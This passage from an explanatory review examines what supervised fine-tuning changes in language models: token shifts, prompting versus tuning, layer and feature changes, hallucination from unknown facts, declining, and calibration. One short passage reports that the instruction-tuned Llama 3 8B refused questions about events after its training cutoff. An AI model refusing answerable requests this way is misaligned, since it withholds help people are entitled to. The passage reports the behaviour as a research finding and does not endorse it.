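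The definition also removes part of the conflict with Raghavendra and colleagues. Because complexity depends on the target score, a tiny program can be enough for 72% while a higher score takes far more information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't specify how short a program must be to count as superficial, because they see no principled cutoff.

Program length is also a different measure from the number of examples, because finding a short program can take a lot of data and computing power. The researchers trained their mathematics adapters on all 395,000 examples they had, but counted only the adapters towards the length.

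### Before and after post-training

The same method can compare different stages of a model's training. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K when its weights were random, whatever program the researchers tried. After pre-training it reached 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little further difference.

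Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes high scores possible and that post-training makes them much easier to reach. This is a more precise version of the idea that tuning brings out existing abilities. A user can supply 1.25 kilobytes in a short prompt but can't be expected to supply 625 kilobytes of training data or adapter weights.

Post-training also raised the highest scores. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. If no program can bring the pre-trained model to 82.8% on GSM8K, post-training must have added something.

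But "later training" here covers much more than instruction tuning. The pre-trained versions come from the end of the first stage of training. SmolLM3 then went through 3.2 trillion more tokens of mid-training, an intermediate stage on selected data, before post-training began. As the researchers note, the post-training data included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, so the comparison can't separate the effect of general instruction tuning from practice for these two tests.

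Some of the measured lengths are probably also much too high. The pre-trained SmolLM3 needed 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes), about the size of a complete new set of weights, to reach its best mathematics score. In principle, a program could instead store the training data, which takes about 30 million bits, and repeat the training. The true gap between the pre-trained and post-trained models may therefore be smaller than measured.

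### Had the base models already seen instructions?

All these experiments rest on the assumption that a base model has learned only from ordinary text. Qwen2.5 is one recent exception, and Olmo 3 is another. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the mid-training data for the Olmo 3 base models contained 5.0 billion tokens from the Flan collection and 1.1 billion from Tulu 3, an instruction-tuning dataset. Together, that is more tokens than Olmo Hybrid's entire instruction-tuning run used. About another 7% of the mix was worked reasoning, much of it written by other models.

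When such a base model follows instructions after 100 examples, this may be partly because it has already had some instruction tuning. The hypothesis would then be true only because developers had moved some of the tuning into pre-training.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 base models. Those trained after November 2023 scored 19 percentage points higher on GSM8K and 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones with the same amount of pre-training computation. The researchers then tuned every model on the same data, including about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the difference between the two groups disappeared. The newer models had probably already met similar tasks in pre-training.

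Instruction data added to pre-training can't account for all the evidence in favour of the hypothesis. LIMA's base model came out in early 2023, before developers commonly reported adding such data. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo because its developers had not intentionally added instruction data, and it gave much the same results as Llama 2. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoided the instruction data in Olmo 3's mid-training by using versions from the end of the first stage. Ordinary web text still contains many questions with answers, for instance on Stack Exchange, but learning from those counts as learning in pre-training under the hypothesis.

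### Which version of the hypothesis survives?

A small set of examples does not bring a model to its best performance on tasks such as mathematics. Accuracy can keep improving long after the model has learned the format, and both human and model judges may miss the difference. The claim that tuning never adds an ability is too strong, although few of these experiments can show whether an ability is new or one the model already had that the prompt failed to bring out.

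Good evidence supports the narrower claim that a strong base model can already do much of what people ask of an assistant, and that a small amount of SFT is enough to make it do so on request. Developers now describe the stage in similar terms. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that SFT teaches formatting and forms the basis for following instructions. He adds that many papers after ChatGPT's release tried to match RLHF with limited SFT, but later work repeatedly found that leading models could not easily do without preference training.

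The claim also doesn't extend to all of post-training. LIMA's training set had about 750,000 tokens, so it was reasonable to doubt that it could add much to a model's knowledge. That argument doesn't apply to post-training at the leading developers, which SemiAnalysis's estimates show is now far larger. In the experiments in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a little SFT on the form of an answer was enough to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, which then improved its reasoning. The model had only 1 billion weights, and it is still unknown whether larger models need even less SFT.

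## Which outputs and which parts of the network change?

If a base model already has most of the abilities that SFT brings out, it should predict most of the same words in an answer as its tuned version. Lin and colleagues tested this by comparing the two models' predictions one token at a time.

First, the tuned model writes an answer, always picking its most likely token. For each position in the answer, Lin and colleagues then give the base model the request and everything the tuned model had written up to that point. They check where the tuned model's chosen token ranks among all possible next tokens, ordered by the base model's probabilities. If it ranks first, the base model would have made the same choice, and they call the position unshifted. They call the position marginal if the token ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

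The researchers used 1,000 requests, a fifth of them harmful. On average, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 ranked 77.7% of Llama-2-Chat's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Llama-2-Chat had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so these figures don't isolate instruction tuning. But the researchers also tested two models that had only had SFT, Vicuna (also tuned from Llama 2) and Mistral-Instruct. They reported that 5% to 7% of tokens shifted in all three pairs, although the average for Llama-2-Chat leaves 7.8% outside the top three. Many of the same words shifted in each pair, including "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To".

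Most of the shifted tokens concerned style or safety. "Thank" opened a polite reply, "Remember" introduced a closing reminder, and "sorry" began an apology or a refusal. Tokens that stated facts were mostly unshifted. In one answer, both models chose the word "Chihuahua" and the same details of the breed's weight and length. The two models differed most at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choices had an average rank better than 5 among the base model's predictions, and near the end the base model sometimes gave them a probability close to 1.

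Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, and took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

### Can a few tokens decide the whole answer?

The test makes agreement more likely because the base model always continues the tuned model's words, never its own. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of the moon landing. The base model's most likely first token is "Explain", which would begin another request, while the tuned model starts with "The". Given "The", the base model might agree with the other 99 tokens of a 100-token answer. The agreement rate would be 99%, even though the base model would have written a list of requests by itself. This could also explain why the two models differ less as an answer goes on, since having more of the answer as context makes it clearer what kind of text comes next.

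Comparing ranks also misses changes in confidence. If a token ranks first both before and after tuning, it counts as unshifted, even if its probability rises from 30% to 95%. Yet sampling from the base model would produce a different token 70% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest this increase in confidence is why sampling settings matter less after tuning.

*Nudging* (2024) reports that the few disagreements between a base model and its tuned version are more common when the base model is uncertain about the next token. Its method lets the base model write most of an answer and inserts the tuned model's tokens where the two would probably disagree.

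Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, measured how much such tokens can matter, though for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead of SFT. They compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with SimpleRL and DAPO. In each comparison, either the original model or the trained version wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the other model chose the next token wherever their predictions differed by more than a set threshold.

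| Training method | Model writing | Model intervening | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without changes | Accuracy with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | Trained | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | Trained | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

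Changing a tenth of the tokens or fewer was enough to produce or remove the entire gain. The base model's substitutes mostly looked reasonable, but they still led to wrong solutions. A word that seems stylistic can therefore affect whether the answer is right, and a low share of shifted tokens doesn't show that tuning had little effect.

SFT doesn't always change so few positions, either. Meng and colleagues also tuned the same base model with SFT on 42,000 examples distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. To compare two distributions P and Q over the next token, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is based on the KL divergence but treats both distributions alike:

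JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q

After reinforcement learning, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues found that SFT changed considerably more positions than DAPO, throughout the answer as well as at the start. SFT also promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three more often. Long reasoning written by another model is probably further from what a base model would write than an ordinary chat reply is. The small shares that Lin and colleagues found may therefore hold for chat data but not for SFT in general, although the two studies used different measures.

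### Can a prompt do the same job?

If tuning mostly changes style, a prompt that demonstrates the style might work almost as well. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a method that prompts the base model without changing its weights. The 1,011-token prompt gives a general description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three requests with example answers. The answers open in a friendly tone, list their points with details and end with a short summary. One request asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer expresses sympathy, explains the ethical problem and suggests alternatives.

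GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. With a few plainly written examples in its prompt, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 averaged 3.18. With URIAL it averaged 4.33, close to Vicuna's 4.46. Much of the gain came from safety, which rose from 1.97 to 4.29, but helpfulness also rose from 3.32 to 4.22. The responses also grew from 87 to 200 words, which may have raised the scores.

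For Mistral 7B and the larger Llama 2, URIAL scored higher than the official tuned version. Lin and colleagues concluded that when the base model is strong, tuning may matter less than people had believed. Zhao and colleagues used the same prompt in an MT-Bench comparison, scored out of 10, that included newer models. In the table, Mistral's tuned version had only SFT, while the Llama versions also had preference training.

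| Base model | Lin and colleagues' test: URIAL | Lin and colleagues' test: tuned | MT-Bench: URIAL | MT-Bench: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.83 | 6.53 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 4.63 | 4.44 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 4.74 | 4.67 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Not tested | Not tested | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | Not tested | Not tested | 6.40 | 8.74 |

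On MT-Bench, every model scored lower with URIAL than with tuning, and both Llama 3 models scored more than two points lower. The prediction that strong base models need less tuning didn't hold on this benchmark. With URIAL, the large Llama 3 scored lower than the large Llama 2, mainly because it did badly on the follow-up questions.

As Zhao and colleagues suspected, the lack of a follow-up in the prompt explains part of this weakness. When they extended URIAL's three examples to two turns each, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73. Mistral 7B's score barely changed, from 5.55 to 5.68.

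Adding more examples didn't close the gap. Scores on first-turn questions rose until the prompt held between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off. Choosing examples carefully helped more. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for a fourth example, and the best one raised Llama 3.1's first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61. They chose it by its results on that same benchmark, but it also raised the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 7.3% to 8.6%.

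These comparisons are between prompting with a handful of examples and the developer's whole post-training. To compare prompting with SFT alone, Zhao and colleagues gave both methods the same examples. On opening questions, the two did about equally well for Mistral with up to 50 examples; beyond that, only SFT kept improving. For Llama 3.1, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best score. On follow-up questions, SFT was clearly better for both models, and it improved with more data even though every training example had only one turn. The prompted models got worse with more examples and fell below the score of the base model given no examples.

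SFT therefore seems to teach something more general than a long prompt does, at least about conversation. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a prompted model copies the style of its examples too literally, and so treats a follow-up as another opening question.

Their experiments also support the earlier finding that tuning on responses alone can teach a model to answer. When they removed the questions from URIAL's examples and kept the answers, Mistral scored 6.94 on opening questions, compared with 6.99 with the full examples and 6.52 with none. Pairing each question with an answer from a different category lowered the score to 4.13. A model can apparently learn from the answers alone, but mismatched pairs teach it to give irrelevant answers.

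### What happens to the weights and to attention?

All the models in these studies are transformers, which represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads add information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. Researchers can compare a model's weights before and after tuning, or its activations, which are the vectors it computes for a particular text.

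SFT changes the weights only slightly. Meng and colleagues measured this with a ratio they took from Wu, Yang and colleagues' *Shadow-FT* (2025):

σ = Σ|W_before − W_after| / (Σ|W_before| + Σ|W_after|)

On average, SFT changed the weights of Qwen2.5-32B by about 0.7% of the average weight size (σ = 0.00347), and those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by about 1.9%. Reinforcement learning with the same number of examples and training steps changed the weights of both models by about 0.3%. But a model has billions of weights, and many small changes in the same direction can add up to a large change in its output.

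To find out what the changes do, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, measured how much each token of a prompt influences the response. For a prompt token xₙ and a response token yₘ, the influence is the probability that yₘ would lose if xₙ were missing:

I(n, m) = p(yₘ | context) − p(yₘ | context without xₙ)

They estimated this from gradients, because removing each token in turn would take too long. They then combined the influences into one score per prompt token, which is higher when the token affects many parts of the response. Before a final normalisation, a token that influences 16 response tokens equally scores 8 times as high as one that influences only one.

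On three sets of requests, instruction words scored higher in Vicuna than in LLaMA, its base model. On LIMA's test requests, for example, the averages were 1.56 and 1.27. These words also scored higher when Vicuna did what the user asked (1.62) than when it did not (1.28). When asked to identify the tone of an email, both models began by copying the email, but only Vicuna went on to name the tone, and the instruction influenced its response throughout.

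This fits the idea that tuned models rely more on the instruction. But each model was analysed on its own responses, and any response that follows the instruction is likely to depend on the instruction's wording. So the higher scores could be a result of following instructions as well as a cause.

Wu, Yao and colleagues also used each attention head's weights to work out which pairs of words it connects most strongly, independent of any particular response. They compared 45 verbs common in instructions, such as "write" and "classify", with about 3,000 other frequent verbs. For each verb, they took the heads whose number of word pairs with that verb had changed, and calculated the share in which it had risen. A share of 50% means no overall trend.

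| Layers | LLaMA, instruction verbs | LLaMA, frequent verbs | Mistral, instruction verbs | Mistral, frequent verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 66% | 50% | 69% | 53% |
| 9–16 | 62% | 51% | 56% | 52% |
| 17–24 | 52% | 51% | 67% | 53% |
| 25–32 | 43% | 49% | 57% | 52% |

Only the differences in layers 1 to 8 were statistically significant, but they appeared in both model families. This suggests that tuning helps the early layers connect instruction verbs with related words. The pattern in later layers depends on the model.

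The feed-forward networks changed less. Wu, Yao and colleagues extracted the main directions in each network's weights, listed the words closest to each direction and asked ChatGPT to describe what the words had in common. The share of these concepts useful for writing rose from 51.5% in LLaMA to 53.5% in Vicuna, and the share useful for coding rose from 28.6% to 29.5%. The share useful for translation fell from 26.3% to 25.3%. These shifts are small and depend on ChatGPT's labels. In the middle layers, ChatGPT could interpret only about 60% of the directions.

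### Which layers change most?

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the later layers change most. They chose Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights because the developers had released versions trained with SFT but not preference training. They ran the same texts through each base model and its tuned version and compared the activations layer by layer.

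One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares which texts a layer represents as similar in the two models. It equals 1 if the pattern of similarities is the same in both, even if the vectors have rotated. In the 32-billion-weight model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The average position of the vectors moved by less than 1 unit through most of the network, but by more than 12 in the final five layers.

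Part of this would happen even if tuning changed every layer equally, because each layer works on the output of the one before and small changes can accumulate. Zhao, Gong and colleagues also tuned the models on another dataset and measured how far the attention weights themselves moved. In the model with 13 billion weights, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers and over 0.10 in the last, so accumulation can't be the whole explanation.

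However, a large change is not necessarily an important one. Zhao, Gong and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the base and tuned models to see which ones affected performance. In the 13-billion-weight model, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping the middle raised it by 0.003. The researchers report a similar pattern across other tests and models. But these differences are only one to three questions in a thousand, and MMLU mainly tests knowledge, which SFT is not expected to change much, so the result is too weak to show which layers make a model follow instructions.

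They obtained larger differences by placing LoRA adapters in only some of the layers, which restricted where SFT could act. They kept the number of trainable weights about the same and tested the models on GSM8K. The best arrangement for the 7-billion-weight model used one fifth of the layers, away from both ends, and scored 37.5%, compared with 28% for adapters in every layer. For the two larger models, the gain was about 3 points. Adapters in only the last fifth of the layers did poorly, scoring 13.5% in the smallest model, compared with 19% for adapters in every layer.

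So the last layers change most when tuning can change every layer, but changing them alone doesn't work well. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers picked the best of several arrangements, and the model with 32 billion weights scored 32% at best, against 37.5% for the one with 7 billion. Something in the training set-up, such as the learning rate, may have lowered the scores.

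### What do sparse autoencoders add?

Activations are hard to interpret because one number in a vector can help represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers can often describe in words what a feature responds to, such as refusals or Python code.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) uses autoencoders that Google had trained for Gemma 3 1B IT. This model was already instruction-tuned, so the study shows the effects of further SFT, not those of a base model's first instruction tuning. Chopra tuned four copies of the model, each on a different task, and compared activations before and after tuning at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26. The table gives the layer 22 cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

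| Task | Training examples | Similarity of activations | Similarity of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Responding to harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The activations hardly changed direction, but the features changed a lot. Chopra takes this as evidence that SFT changes what the representations mean much more than one would think from the raw activations.

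The autoencoders may exaggerate the difference because they set any feature below a threshold to zero. Suppose two features have strengths of 1.1 and 0.9 before tuning and 0.9 and 1.1 afterwards, with a threshold of 1. The cosine similarity of the two pairs is 0.98. After the threshold is applied, the pairs become 1.1 and 0, and 0 and 1.1, and their similarity drops to zero. The autoencoders were also trained only on the original model, so they may describe the tuned one less accurately. Repeating the comparison with random changes of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from the method.

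Chopra also looked for the features that tuning was most likely to switch on or off. At layer 22, four of the ten features found after training on inference related to computer code, as did five of the twenty found after training on mathematics, although neither task involves programming. But these are small numbers of features.

Chopra claims that safety training, unlike the other tasks, affects early layers more than late ones, but the study's similarity scores suggest the opposite. After safety training, the features had a similarity of 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, so the later layer changed more, as it did for every other task. Chopra based the claim on a count of 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. These counts reflect the number of unusual directions of change, three at layer 7 and one at layer 22, because Chopra selected the ten most affected features for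 each direction.

### What remains unexplained

The studies agree that the later layers change most. Wu, Yao and colleagues also found that the word pairs that attention heads connect differed more between LLaMA and Vicuna in deeper layers. In the OLMo 2 models, the prediction of the next token also forms in the last layers. When Zhao, Gong and colleagues tried to read the next token directly from each layer of the largest model, accuracy on text from MMLU was below 5% for the first 50 layers and then rose to over 60%. A change in wording would therefore probably appear late in the network, while the early changes to instruction verbs could help the model recognise what the user wants.

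This division of labour is plausible, but none of the experiments tests it. They compare networks before and after tuning, and the few that intervene measure benchmark accuracy, not whether the model answers a request or merely continues it. None of them traces a changed word, such as the "Thank" at the start of a reply, back to the weights responsible for it.

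## What happens to a model's knowledge, confidence and variety of answers?

Lin and colleagues found that base models and their tuned versions mostly agreed on the tokens that stated facts. But demonstrations often contain facts that a model did not pick up in pre-training, and SFT makes the model more likely to state those as well. In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that training on such facts teaches a model to make things up.

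### Schulman's argument

The Decoder, a news site that reported on the talk, gives two of Schulman's examples. One demonstration gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of Star Wars. If the pre-training data included this fact, the model learns to give an answer it already has. The other demonstration gives *Solo* as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the pre-training data didn't include the film, the model can't get the answer from what it has learned. It may instead learn to answer such questions with a confident title, whether or not it has the right one. A correct demonstration can therefore encourage wrong answers to other questions.

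Conversely, if the demonstrated answer is "I don't know" but the model has learned the fact, training teaches it to withhold facts it has learned.

Developers can't easily avoid either mistake, because the people who write demonstrations don't know which facts the model has. Having another model write them doesn't help. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, as in Alpaca's recipe, would make up more facts. Alpaca did make up facts more often than the model it had learned from, but a smaller model would be expected to do that anyway.

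Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out the argument at more length and limited it to questions that a model must answer from memory. The argument doesn't cover tasks such as summarising a text in the prompt, which don't require facts from pre-training. Training a model on a fact it doesn't know can have two results. The model may memorise that one answer, which does little harm, or it may generalise and learn to answer questions even when it doesn't know the answer.

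Commenters on Goldberg's post raised two objections. One was that training updates all the weights, so the model might learn the new fact. The other was that in Ouyang and colleagues' ratings, SFT models invented information less often than either GPT-3 or RLHF models. Another commenter replied that the advantage over RLHF was small and held only for the largest model. The ratings covered tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should come from the prompt, so they don't test the argument about memory.

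### Sorting questions by what the model knows

To test the argument, researchers first need a way to tell which facts a model has. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used short questions about facts from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in ten prompts with different solved examples. From each prompt they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, 170 answers in all, and sorted the questions into four categories:

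| Category | Correct answers from the base model | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer, with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer, with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some of the random samples | 17% |
| Unknown | None | 36% |

The label "unknown" seems to be accurate. In the experiments that tuned the model on a single category, it never answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

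Gekhman and colleagues then tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pre-training. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown examples did almost no harm. With further training, the model learned them too, and test accuracy fell.

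A simple regression described the trend well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model had learned, each divided by the size of the dataset. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, learning every known example adds about 3.7 points and learning every unknown one subtracts about 4.2.

The model also got worse at recalling facts it had known well. After training only on unknown facts, it answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at the best stopping point, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell on types of question missing from the training data, though less steeply (the coefficient for U was −3.0). Learning where unfamiliar places are could thus cause errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general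 habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman had argued.

### A bad habit or interference between facts?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same decline in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models but explained it differently. They tuned the models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

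To find the cause, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names were mixtures of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million facts about places with mixed names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while facts about places with codes never lowered it by more than 4 points. This suggests that new facts don't simply teach a model to answer without knowledge, because both kinds of name should then do similar harm.

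Partly scrambled names had effects in between. With 10,000 new facts, the loss grew with the similarity between the base model's internal vectors for the invented names and for real cities:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens scrambled | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token scrambled | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

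Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which each subject has a vector k (its key) and each answer a vector u. After one training step on a new fact with subject j and answer a, the score of any answer y for an old subject h changes by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are dot products, which are large when two vectors point the same way. Suppose the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece. The middle factor raises the score of "Greece", and the last factor extends that increase to every subject with a similar key. Milan's key is similar, so "Greece" may eventually overtake "Italy" as the answer for Milan. If the subject were a random code instead of Bergadena, the middle factor would be just as large, but the code's key would have little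 overlap with Milan's, so the scores for Milan would change little.

Interference is a good explanation for why models lose facts they had, but it doesn't refute the rest of Schulman's argument. The experiment would not detect a model that had learned to make up answers about strings that look like codes but not about real places. It also counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before tuning, whereas Schulman was equally concerned with questions the model could never answer. Since the invented facts all matched places with countries, the experiment doesn't explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw errors spread to other types of question.

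### Facts100

Raghavendra and colleagues taught a model new facts through SFT in a small experiment called Facts100. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pre-training data ends, and wrote two questions about each. One asked for the fact directly, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other needed a further step, such as naming that artist's father.

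Raghavendra and colleagues compared the base model with a version tuned on older multi-step questions. They gave each model the new facts either by SFT or by putting the relevant event in the prompt. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| | Base, direct | Base, multi-step | Tuned, direct | Tuned, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new facts | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| After SFT on the facts | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
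| With the event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

They conclude that tuning for reasoning helps a model absorb new facts and use them. The table supports the claim about using facts better than the claim about absorbing them. SFT on the facts raised multi-step accuracy by 25 points in the base model and 28 in the tuned one, so most of the tuned model's lead existed before this training. With the event in the prompt, the base model gained 22 points and the tuned model 44. The direct questions were also the training prompts, so scores on them after SFT mostly measure memorisation.

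These results are compatible with Gekhman and colleagues'. Facts100 measured whether a model could learn new facts, but not whether it lost old ones. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, the model learned about 95% of the 8,000 unknown facts and forgot some it had known in the same run. Even in Facts100, many of the wrong multi-step answers began with a false account of the news event, though this happened less often in the tuned model.

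### Protecting what the model knows

The simplest remedy is to remove unknown facts from the demonstrations. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, this prevented most of the later decline without lowering accuracy at the best stopping point. They report that Meta likewise matched its instruction-tuning examples for Llama 3 to the model's existing knowledge. But keeping only the facts a model knows best is too strict. Training on highly known facts gave 40.5% accuracy on the test questions, compared with 43.6% for "maybe known" facts. The model apparently also needs training on facts it recalls less reliably.

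Stopping training early also works, but it may conflict with other goals. Human ratings of InstructGPT kept improving over many passes through the demonstrations, and the best stopping point may vary between tasks in a mixed dataset.

Kaplan and colleagues tried two other methods. The first updates only the attention weights. The model learned the question-and-answer format but only 1% of the new facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. The second, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts. The developer first tunes the model briefly on known facts and saves a copy, then trains on everything with a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to the copy's. This reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new ones. Neither LoRA nor limiting how far the weights could move worked nearly as well.

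Ordinary instruction data does less damage than a list of unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues also tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 of Alpaca's examples:

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention weights only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

After standard SFT, the model's accuracy was only about 2.5 points below where it started. Accuracy had first risen, probably because the model was learning to answer in the expected form. Some of the facts it then lost may still be in the weights, as Kaplan and colleagues note that interference could block recall of a fact without erasing it.

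### Training a model to decline

Unknown facts can also serve as examples of when to decline. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the tuned model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. For every 100 questions, this works out as follows:

| Training answer for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
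|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36 | 22 | 41 |

The model gave about 35 fewer wrong answers, but also 7 fewer right ones. With longer training, accuracy on the questions the model answered no longer fell, though it declined to answer slightly more often. These results come from one model giving short factual answers. A long reply may mix known and unknown facts, so a developer would have to decide which sentences to replace.

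The 7 lost answers are a mild case of the withholding that Schulman described. Raghavendra and colleagues found a stronger case in the official instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, which they had considered using for Facts100. The model refused questions about events after its training data ended, and their attempts to train away these refusals made its behaviour worse in other ways, so they left it out of the experiment.

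Schulman proposed using SFT to teach a model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a right answer, a low one for declining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0 and −3. If the model has a probability p of being right, the average reward for answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is greater than 75%. Training would therefore favour answering above that level and declining below it, and nobody would need to know which facts the model has learned. SFT has to come first so that the model sometimes declines during reinforcement learning.

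Schulman conceded that OpenAI's reward models at the time did not give such a signal. They learned from choices between two answers, which give little indication of how much more correct one answer is. Raters also often lacked the information to check a claim.

### Calibration

Knowing when to decline depends on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives a confidence of p, a share p is correct:

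P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Of 100 answers that a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. The confidence can be stated in words, such as "I'm fairly sure", or implied by the probability that the model assigns to its answer, and the two can differ.

Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, explains how imitation leads to overconfident wording. Let h be something the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't. A model that imitates the demonstrator as well as it can writes text x with probability

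P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h)

This is the same as guessing h and then writing as if the guess were certain. Suppose a model gives Dodoma a 60% chance of being the capital of Tanzania and Dar es Salaam 40%, and its demonstrators knew such facts and stated them plainly. The model will then name Dodoma 60% of the time and Dar es Salaam 40%, in the same assured tone. Even if its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, a reader who sees only one answer can't tell how uncertain the model was.

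Gao expects reinforcement learning to help, because an overconfident model earns less reward, but that depends on how answers are rewarded. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns nothing, always naming Dodoma earns 0.6 points on average, while alternating as above earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Training then pushes the probability of "Dodoma" towards 100%, which improves the model's answers but worsens its calibration, because it has learned nothing new about Tanzania.

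According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but much less closely afterwards. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much of this loss of calibration came from SFT. SFT can also make a model more certain. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, repeated passes over the training data did this, but they also raised accuracy, so the added certainty may not have harmed calibration.

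### Fewer different answers

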